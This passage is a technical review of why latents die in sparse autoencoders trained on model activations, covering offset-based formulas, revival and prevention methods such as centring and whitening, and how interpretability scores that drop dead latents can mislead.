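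Among $N$ inputs, the largest value of the varying part is about $C$ of its standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A latent is dead by ReLU if its constant part is so negative that even this largest value can't lift it above zero, which means below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. The share of latents for which this holds is

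$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dimension $d$ has cancelled out, so the formula applies equally to narrow and wide models.

Under TopK, a latent has to beat its competitors. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant parts differ so much between latents that nearly the same ones win on every input. The bar is then roughly the value that only a share $k/n$ of the constant parts exceed, which is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ of their standard deviations above zero. Replacing zero with this bar gives

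$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The table shows the results of the formulas for 100,000 inputs, with an added column for $k = 256$.

| $\gamma$ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 | Never in the top 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | 84% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | 94% |
| 50 | 47% | 99.0% | 96% |
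| limit | 50% | 99.2% | 97% |

The shares in the last two columns include the latents that are never positive. At $\gamma = 5$ and $k = 64$, 94% of the latents are dead at the start, including about a fifth of all latents that ReLU alone keeps at zero. Quadrupling $k$ noticeably reduces the dead share at $\gamma = 5$ but has much less effect at $\gamma = 15$, where the offset largely determines how the latents rank.

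The offset also damages live latents by making some of them positive on practically every input. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, there are as many of these as there are latents that are never positive. At $\gamma = 15$, each group contains 39% of the latents, leaving only 22% whose sign depends on the input.

Increasing the sample to 10 million inputs raises $C$ to 5.2, but reduces the share of latents that are never positive at $\gamma = 5$ only from 20% to 15%.

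### How well the formulas fit

On artificial activations with a single dominant coordinate, the ReLU formula closely matched the measured death rates, and the TopK formula became accurate once $\gamma$ exceeded about 3. Simon and colleagues then computed $\gamma$ for 454 model-layer pairs from 19 models and counted the dead latents in untrained autoencoders. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK.

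These correlations are strong for a formula with no fitted constants. But a rank correlation shows only that layers with a higher $\gamma$ tend to have more dead latents, not that the predicted percentages are right. Layers of the same model also tend to be similar, so the data provide less evidence than 454 independent observations would.

The result depends on how one measures $\gamma$. Simon and colleagues first rescale each token's activation vector to a common size. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, the reverse of what the theory predicts, because the layers with the worst offsets were also those where activation vectors differed most in size between tokens. The adjustment is justified because, when the biases are zero, doubling an activation vector doubles every pre-activation without changing their signs or ranking. Differences in size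 between tokens therefore inflate $\sigma$ without affecting which latents die.

The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths when activations have heavy tails, with more extreme values than a normal distribution. In some layers of ESM3 and a related protein model, with $\gamma$ between about 5 and 15, the number of latents dead by ReLU was 5–15% lower than predicted. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 values of the varying part was typically 8 standard deviations above zero, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. The formula predicts that a latent whose constant part is six standard deviations below zero is dead, but in this layer a few inputs make it fire, so it counts as live even though it gets a gradient only on those inputs. The formulas can also predict too few deaths because they leave out other causes, such as activations that vary in only a few directions.

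Simon and colleagues counted dead latents over 100,000 inputs because the dead share levelled off at about that number. However, latents that fire as rarely as some of Bricken and colleagues' readable ones could be silent throughout such a sample and be wrongly counted as dead. This hardly matters for untrained latents with a large offset, but it could inflate the count after training.

### Which latents recover during training

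Many latents that are dead at the start of training later revive. On artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, those that were dead because TopK never selected them revived within about 200,000 training steps. At first, the latents best aligned with $\mu$ are selected on every input, and their activations grow until they reconstruct the offset. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the activation needed to reach the top $k$, so other latents can be selected. Freezing the bias $b$ hardly affected this recovery.

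Whether latents that are dead by ReLU revive depends entirely on the bias $b$. The constant part of their pre-activation is $w \cdot (\mu - b)$, which disappears as $b$ approaches $\mu$. When Simon and colleagues froze $b$, these latents never revived. When they trained $b$, it reached about 99% of $\mu$ within 200,000 steps for $\gamma$ up to 5, but only about 90% after 2 million steps for $\gamma \approx 20$. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, $b$ had covered only 50–70% of the distance to $\mu$ after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

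The bias is slow to adjust partly because it may have to move far. An optimiser like Adam typically moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. In AlphaFold3, the vector $\mu$ has 384 coordinates and a length of about 80,000. Even if $\mu$ were spread evenly over its coordinates, each coordinate of $b$ would have to move by about 4,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, that would take about 4 million steps, while their standard training run has 100,000. Encoder weights don't have this problem, because a small change in a weight has a large effect when the input is large.

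Live latents also slow the bias's learning. Once they have learned to reconstruct the offset, little error remains to move the bias. With all the weights frozen, the bias reached 99% of $\mu$ within about 120,000 steps at $\gamma = 20$. In normal training, it reached only about 87% after a million steps.

Two layers can therefore start with the same share of dead latents and end with different shares. A layer of AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of the latents were dead at the start in both. But $\mu$ has a length of about 500 in the ESM3 layer and is 160 times as long in the AlphaFold3 layer. After the same amount of training, the share of dead latents had fallen to 83% for ESM3 but was still 98% for AlphaFold3.

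The downward pressure that revives latents by opening places in the top $k$ also pushes some latents below zero, where they become dead by ReLU. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths offset half of the revivals, and at $\gamma = 30$ they offset nearly all of them. On a layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. The total number of dead latents can therefore stay flat even when many latents revive and many others die.

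### Activations that vary in only a few directions

Removing the offset solved the problem of dead latents in nearly all the models at the layers Simon and colleagues studied most closely. The exception was Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, where 73% of latents were dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end, even with the offset removed.

Evo1's activations have 4,096 coordinates, but four principal components account for 99% of their variance. An extreme case shows why this kills latents. If the activations varied along a single direction, each latent's pre-activation would be a fixed weight times one shared number. The $k$ latents with the largest weights would fire whenever that number was positive, and the $k$ with the most negative weights whenever it was negative. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, only 128 could ever fire, and 98.4% would be dead. Evo1's activations vary enough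 in other directions for more latents to fire occasionally.

The variance of a latent's pre-activation is $w^T \Sigma w$, where $w$ is the latent's encoder weight vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If a few directions hold nearly all the variance, latents aligned with them have much larger pre-activations than the rest. In Evo1, the median pre-activation variance was 2.9 times as high for live latents as for dead ones. A latent with lower variance can still survive if it peaks on inputs where the dominant latents don't.

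To measure how concentrated the variance is, Simon and colleagues use the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along principal component $i$. If $m$ components share the variance equally, the effective rank is $m$. For Evo1 it is about 3.

Wang and colleagues (2025) are credited with linking dead latents to low rank in the outputs of attention blocks. The effective ranks of those outputs were 1,000 to 2,400, so the problem was far milder than in Evo1.

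### Methods that revive dead latents

Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point toward directions the autoencoder reconstructs badly. It needs no gradient, so it can restart a latent regardless of why it died, but it doesn't remove the cause. If the new directions are copies of badly reconstructed inputs, a large offset would make them nearly identical. At $\gamma = 15$, a typical input has a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with $\mu$, so the restarted latents would fire on almost every input.

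Anthropic's ghost gradients method computes a second reconstruction from the dead latents and trains them on its error. The signal scales with the exponential of a latent's pre-activation, which is never exactly zero. This can help latents that sparsity pressure has pushed slightly below zero, and Simon and colleagues found partial improvements on some models. The method did not fix deaths caused by an offset. They suspect that the signal is too weak there, which is consistent with the exponential falling from 0.37 at a pre-activation of −1 to 0.00005 at −10.

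The most widely used method is probably the auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues. The dead latents with the highest pre-activations try to reconstruct what the live ones have missed. If $\hat{e}$ is their reconstruction of the error $e$, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2,$$

where Simon and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/32. A latent that keeps losing the competition for the top $k$ now gets a gradient, and it learns to represent something the others don't.

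In Bouchacourt and Brison's Gemini autoencoders, the auxiliary loss cut the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4% at $k = 64$ and from 14.1% to 2.0% at $k = 128$. They had already removed the offset by setting the initial bias to the centre of the data, so the deaths that occurred without the auxiliary loss probably came from competition, which is the cause this loss can address.

The auxiliary loss works less well with a large offset. On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, it reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 25%. On the worst models in Simon and colleagues' first comparison, it couldn't bring the share below 75%. One reason is that the auxiliary reconstruction also applies ReLU, so latents with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. The loss also doesn't speed up the bias, which made almost the same progress without it.

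The auxiliary loss keeps latents from falling below zero while the threshold for the top $k$ is dropping. At $\gamma$ between 5 and 20, it prevented nearly all new deaths by ReLU. From about 25, the drop was too steep for it to prevent them, and most latents that were dead by ReLU had been so from the start. However, in one artificial experiment at $\gamma = 40$, the auxiliary loss brought the dead share close to zero, but only after about 800,000 steps.

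The auxiliary loss can also give dead latents the wrong target. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct far more than the full dictionary's remaining error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each nested group its own auxiliary loss, based on that group's error. This reduced the number of dead latents, especially at low L0, but did not eliminate them.

### Methods that prevent death from the start

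Mean-centring removes the offset by setting the initial bias to $b = \mu$. This makes the constant part of every pre-activation zero, so the bias doesn't have to move to the mean during training. At the start of training, mean-centring cut the share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to near zero on ESM3. On layer 24 of ESM3, the share stayed near zero throughout training. It barely changed in low-$\gamma$ models such as GPT-2, as the theory predicts.

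The mean can be a bad centre because, in four of the 19 models, a few tokens with very large activations pull it away from most of the data. On layer 16 of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of the latents were dead without centring, 89% with the mean as the centre, and none with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Simon and colleagues therefore recommend the geometric median.

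Whitening corrects for activations that vary in only a few directions. It rotates the centred activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance. The table gives the share of dead latents before training. For each model, it shows the layer with the most dead latents after centring.

| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of dimensions | Unprepared | Centred | Whitened |
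|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, 1 | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 4 | 1.80 | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, 11 | 45.53 | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |

Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. A rank below this threshold is a reasonable warning sign of dead latents, but it doesn't reliably predict them. Of the eight models below the threshold, five had more than 20% dead latents after centring, while the other three had at most 2.3%. No model above the threshold had more than 1%.

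Whitening also changes what the autoencoder learns, because a direction that had a thousandth of another's variance then counts just as much in the reconstruction loss, whether it carries information or noise. Partial whitening may be a sensible compromise. In Evo1, the share of dead latents reached zero when the variances were only about 60% of the way to equal on a logarithmic scale.

Wang and colleagues instead leave the data unchanged and initialize the latents within the directions of highest variance. This suits the moderately low ranks they studied, but on Evo1 it prevented deaths only when all 8,192 latents started within one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

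A strong sparsity penalty can still kill latents later in training, even with centring or whitening, and keeping more latents alive can make the autoencoder less sparse. Simon and colleagues trained centred JumpReLU autoencoders on Evo1 and AlphaFold3 with a target L0 of 64. None of the latents died, but the average L0 rose above 640.

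## What is lost when latents die and what revival restores

Deleting a dead latent doesn't change a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of the data examined, because the latent is always zero on that data. The other latents' activations also stay the same, even under TopK, because a latent that never reaches the top $k$ never displaces another. These results are exact, whereas Wild and Anderson's masking experiment on neurons could show only that no loss of accuracy was detected.

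If 7,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents are dead on a dataset, the dictionary is equivalent on that data to one with 3,000 latents, and someone reading it can skip the dead ones. This fits the ideal described by Bricken and colleagues, in which every latent is either meaningful or completely dead. Their ideal doesn't limit how many may be dead.

However, this reply only compares a dictionary with a trimmed copy of itself. If the dead latents had stayed alive, training might have produced a dictionary that represents more concepts or represents the same ones more cleanly. The usual scores might not reveal the difference, because they exclude dead latents.

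### Concepts without a latent of their own

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They used an L1 penalty and counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

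| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Dead latents reduced the benefit of the extra size but didn't cancel it, since the largest dictionary still has over four times as many live latents as the middle one. Training compute grows with the number of latents, dead or alive, so by the end of training roughly two thirds of it was wasted on latents that never fire.

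Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the team found in the largest dictionary latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing, while nearly 22 million of the dictionary's latents were dead.

Latent death may not be the reason these concepts were missing. Suppose a dictionary's live latents cover concepts in order of frequency, and the concept ranked $r$ occurs $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. With 11.7 million live latents, the dictionary covers concepts down to rank 11.7 million. Reviving all the dead latents would extend this to rank 33.6 million, where concepts are about a third as frequent as those at rank 11.7 million.

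Under these assumptions, dead latents explain a missing borough only if people mention it less often than the actual dictionary requires, by a factor of less than three. Mentions of Westminster probably outnumber those of Havering by far more than that, so some boroughs could be missing even from a dictionary with no dead latents. The team thought it quite likely that they would need orders of magnitude more latents to find every feature, a much larger shortfall than a factor of three.

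The calculation may overstate what revival restores. Larger dictionaries often split existing features into finer ones, so many of the revived latents might not represent new concepts.

It is also hard to tell whether a borough is missing because it is rarely mentioned or because its latent died. A latent learns only when it fires, so one that responds to a rarely mentioned borough gets few chances to improve before the sparsity penalty stops it from firing. Some of the missing boroughs may therefore have had latents that died because the boroughs were rarely mentioned.

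A latent for a rare concept, such as a particular borough, may also exist but count as dead because it did not fire in the 10 million tokens. Deleting it would not change the reconstructions in the sample, but it could remove the concept from the dictionary.

With so many latents, even very low densities matter. If each of the nearly 22 million silent latents fired on one token in 100 million, an average of about 0.2 would fire per token of new text, so deleting them all would change the code on up to about a fifth of tokens. Researchers should run a dictionary this large on far more than 10 million tokens, including specialised text, before discarding its dead latents.

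A code can still partly describe a concept that has no latent of its own. The smallest dictionary has a latent for popular tourist attractions that responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge, while the largest has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. Without that latent, a code can still describe the bridge as a tourist attraction, and perhaps use another latent to place it in San Francisco. Similarly, latents for London and for local government could describe a borough without identifying it. The description would be correct, but someone searching the dictionary for that borough would not find a latent for it.

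### Whether a network can run out of features

A simple enough network may have no more concepts to represent, though the coverage objection assumes that it does. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (2025) studies a deep Q network that learned a simple task by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. This kind of network estimates the future reward of each available action. Autoencoders trained on it found some interpretable features but also had many dead latents.

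The most effective networks tended to produce autoencoders with a consistent number of dead latents. The study suggests that these autoencoders may have found the "true" number of features needed for the task, and that more live latents would not have helped. If so, a high share of dead latents means the dictionary was too wide.

A consistent count of live latents is weak evidence that a network has a fixed number of features. Networks that solve the same small task well may have activations of similar shape, and latents die when activations vary in only a few directions, whether or not there are features left to find. A stronger test would train dictionaries of several widths on the same network. If the network had a fixed number of features, the number of live latents should level off as the dictionary grows.

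The number of live latents doesn't seem to have levelled off in language models. It rose from 1.0 million to 2.7 million and then to 11.7 million across the three Claude dictionaries, though training time also differed between them, so the comparison isn't controlled.

### Whether surviving latents have to cover more

Dead latents could also make the live ones harder to interpret. If only 3,000 of 10,000 latents are live, each of those may represent several features, a possibility that Simon and colleagues raise. That would bring back the superposition that the autoencoder was meant to undo. Alternatively, each live latent may still represent one feature, with the rest of the activation left unexplained.

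Mean-centring prevents deaths caused by a constant offset, so it can help show what is lost when latents die. Simon and colleagues first tried it on artificial activations with 50 coordinates. Each activation combined five of 100 known directions with a large offset. The autoencoder had 100 latents, just enough for one per direction. They measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest match in the learned dictionary. The average was 0.38 without centring and 0.97 with it.

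The lower figure is close to chance, because the best match among 100 random directions in 50 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. An uncentred dictionary with most of its latents dead would score poorly even if the live ones were perfect, since a true direction without its own live latent can match another only by chance. The score therefore depends on both how many true directions have live latents and how accurate those latents are.

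With offsets this large, Simon and colleagues found that 75–90% of latents stayed dead. If the other 10–25% had each matched a true direction exactly, and the remaining directions had matched at chance level, the average would have been roughly 0.41 to 0.51. The actual average was lower, so it seems that few latents survived and that those survivors matched the true directions poorly.

The test on real activations used layer 24 of the protein model ESM3 and 187 biological concepts from a protein database. Simon and colleagues chose concepts that an earlier protein model had represented at least moderately well, to avoid searching for concepts that no latent was likely to track. They counted a concept as captured if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of a latent's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

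| Latents | Concepts captured, uncentred | Concepts captured, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured more concepts than the uncentred one of 8,192. The number of live latents probably doesn't fully explain this. Widening the uncentred dictionary from 2,048 to 8,192 latents added 12 concepts, while centring the smaller one added 39. In other experiments on the same layer, about 75% of latents died without centring. If the same share died at every width here, both changes would have raised the number of live latents from about 500 to about 2,000.

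That estimate is uncertain because these dictionaries allowed only 16 active latents per input, compared with 64 in the other experiments, and a lower limit usually leaves more latents dead. If the share of dead latents rose with width, widening the uncentred dictionary added fewer live latents than assumed in the estimate.

Still, centring does more than keep latents alive, and any of its other effects could also improve the dictionary. Until an uncentred autoencoder's bias has learned the offset, some of the 16 active latents must reconstruct it on every input. Centring frees them to represent what varies between inputs. On the artificial data, it also reduced the reconstruction error about tenfold and made the results less sensitive to the learning rate.

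Simon and colleagues also report that applying layer normalisation to ESM3's activations reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 20%, yet the resulting dictionary captured fewer concepts than the one trained without it. Keeping latents alive is therefore not enough to make them represent the expected concepts. An experiment could isolate the effect of death by centring the activations in every run and varying only the number of latents allowed to learn.

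### Removing a dominant direction

Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) come close to such a comparison, because they subtract the mean in every run. They study language models in which a few coordinates take enormous values on some tokens. These massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. For one set of autoencoders, they remove this component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards, a method they call bypass.

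Bypass increased the number of live latents in every model in the table below. Delisle and Tan count a latent as alive if it fires on more than about 0.094% of tokens, so some latents counted as inactive do fire, but rarely. They measured readability with an automated interpretability score, in which one language model describes each latent and another tests the description. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested the 100 latents whose removal hurts the model's predictions most, and 100 random live latents.

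| Model | Live latents, standard → bypass | Total | Score of top 100 | Score of random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,962 → 3,070 | 3,072 | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.753 → 0.757 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6,552 → 7,223 | 8,192 | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.773 → 0.755 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,098 → 7,638 | 14,336 | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.789 → 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9,795 → 11,996 | 16,384 | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.819 → 0.805 |
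| Gemma-2-2B | 7,501 → 8,047 | 9,216 | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.832 → 0.806 |

The improvements don't match the number of revived latents. GPT-2 gained only 108 live latents but had the largest rise in the score of its top 100, while Llama gained over 2,000 and its top latents became harder to describe. The scores of random latents changed little in any model, which counts against the idea that live latents are generally less interpretable when others are dead.

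The size of the gains also depends on which language model is the judge. When the two models swapped roles, the top latents in GPT-2 improved by 0.05, from 0.665 to 0.715, which is about a fifth of the gain in the table.

Delisle and Tan have a better explanation for the low scores of the top latents. TopK doesn't penalise large activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the dominant component in many equally good ways. It can use one latent that points along the component, or several that point only partly along it and whose other parts cancel. Training usually finds a combination of several latents, which differs between random seeds. Removing one of them breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so that latent ranks as important even though it may not correspond to anything in particular.

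They support this by checking whether important latents reappear in a dictionary trained from another seed. In standard dictionaries for Qwen, only 6% of the top 50 latents reappeared, compared with 99.5% after bypass. But much of this kind of improvement is possible without changing the dictionary. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with the dominant component from the ranking, 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 reappeared, depending on the model.

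The new ranking was also more useful for changing a model's behaviour. The task was to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five latents, while leaving that preference alone when only an irrelevant noun changed. In Pythia-1.4B, edits chosen from the original top 50 never succeeded, while edits chosen from the filtered ranking of the same dictionary succeeded 31.9% of the time. Bypass achieved 37.5%, so most of the gain did not require reviving any latents.

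In another experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan started one latent along the dominant component and then trained the autoencoder as usual. The median number of live latents fell from 2,864 to 2,106, but the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared across seeds rose from 5.5% to 68%. Reconstruction became slightly worse, with the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant component rising from 14.9% to 16.5%. One would expect this if having fewer live latents mainly reduced coverage.

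Bypass reduced the same kind of error in every model where it was measured. The reduction was largest in Qwen, at 34%, where the number of live latents also grew by half. However, about two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from the 1.9% of tokens with unusually large activations. On those tokens, about 63 of the standard autoencoder's 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with the dominant component. Freeing those slots for other latents probably contributed more to the improvement than reviving dead latents did.

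Bypass also did not make the latents much better for classification. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents at a time for four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

Together with the ESM3 results, this suggests that dead latents and poor latents often have a common cause. An offset or a dominant direction can kill some latents and make others use their activity to reconstruct it. Removing it treats both problems, so a better dictionary with fewer dead latents doesn't show that the dead latents made the old one worse.

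### Scores that leave out dead latents

Automated scoring pipelines drop dead latents, sometimes without reporting how many, so a published average describes only the survivors.

Suppose two dictionaries each have 10,000 latents and an average L0 of 40, and their live latents have the same distribution of scores, with 70% above 0.75.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 9,000 | 2,000 |
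| Average score of live latents | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Live latents scoring above 0.75 | 6,300 | 1,400 |
| Average density of live latents | 0.44% | 2% |

The dictionaries have similar average scores, but A has 4,900 more well-described latents. Its average latent also fires on less than a quarter as many tokens, so A probably makes finer distinctions.

Counting each dead latent as a zero would separate A from B, with averages of 0.72 and 0.16. This is a poor solution because deleting B's dead latents would raise its average back to 0.80 without changing its code. The 0.80 average correctly describes B's live latents, but it doesn't measure how much they cover.

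Leaving dead latents out of the average can also make revival look harmful. If a training method revived 3,000 latents in B with an average score of 0.60, and the original 2,000 stayed the same, the average would fall from 0.80 to 0.68, even though the new dictionary would contain everything readable in the old one and more. Conversely, a method that killed hard-to-describe latents would raise the average.

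Something similar seems to have happened on ESM3. Simon and colleagues scored latents by how similar their most activating inputs are according to a separate protein model. The uncentred dictionary had about 1,400 live latents, while about 5,000 latents in the centred one had scores above zero. The centred dictionary had about twice as many coherent latents, meaning those that scored above 0.5, but their share among latents with nonzero scores fell by more than 40%. For example, if 300 of the 1,400 had scored above 0.5, then about 600 of the 5,000 would have, and the share would have dropped from 21% to 12%.

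Simon and colleagues describe the surviving latents as more monosemantic after centring. The dictionary as a whole does have more latents at every level of the monosemanticity score, but the share of live latents scoring above 0.5 is no higher, so the average live latent is not more monosemantic by that measure.

The cut-off for counting a latent as alive can also bias a score. Delisle and Tan set theirs at about 0.094% of tokens and drew their random latents only from those above it, which would exclude a latent like the one Bricken and colleagues found for the journal PLOS One. Such a sample can miss many of the specific, rarely active latents that sparse codes are supposed to provide.

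Weighting scores by how often latents fire, as Smith and colleagues recommend, doesn't solve the problem, because dead latents then have a weight of zero. Reviving rare latents also barely changes the weighted score. If each of the 3,000 revived latents in B fired on 0.01% of tokens, together they would add only 0.3 to an average L0 of 40. If the original latents had a weighted average of 0.80, the score would stay at about 0.80 whether or not the new ones were readable. The number of live latents above a stated score would show the difference, provided that the researchers also state how often a latent must fire to be scored.
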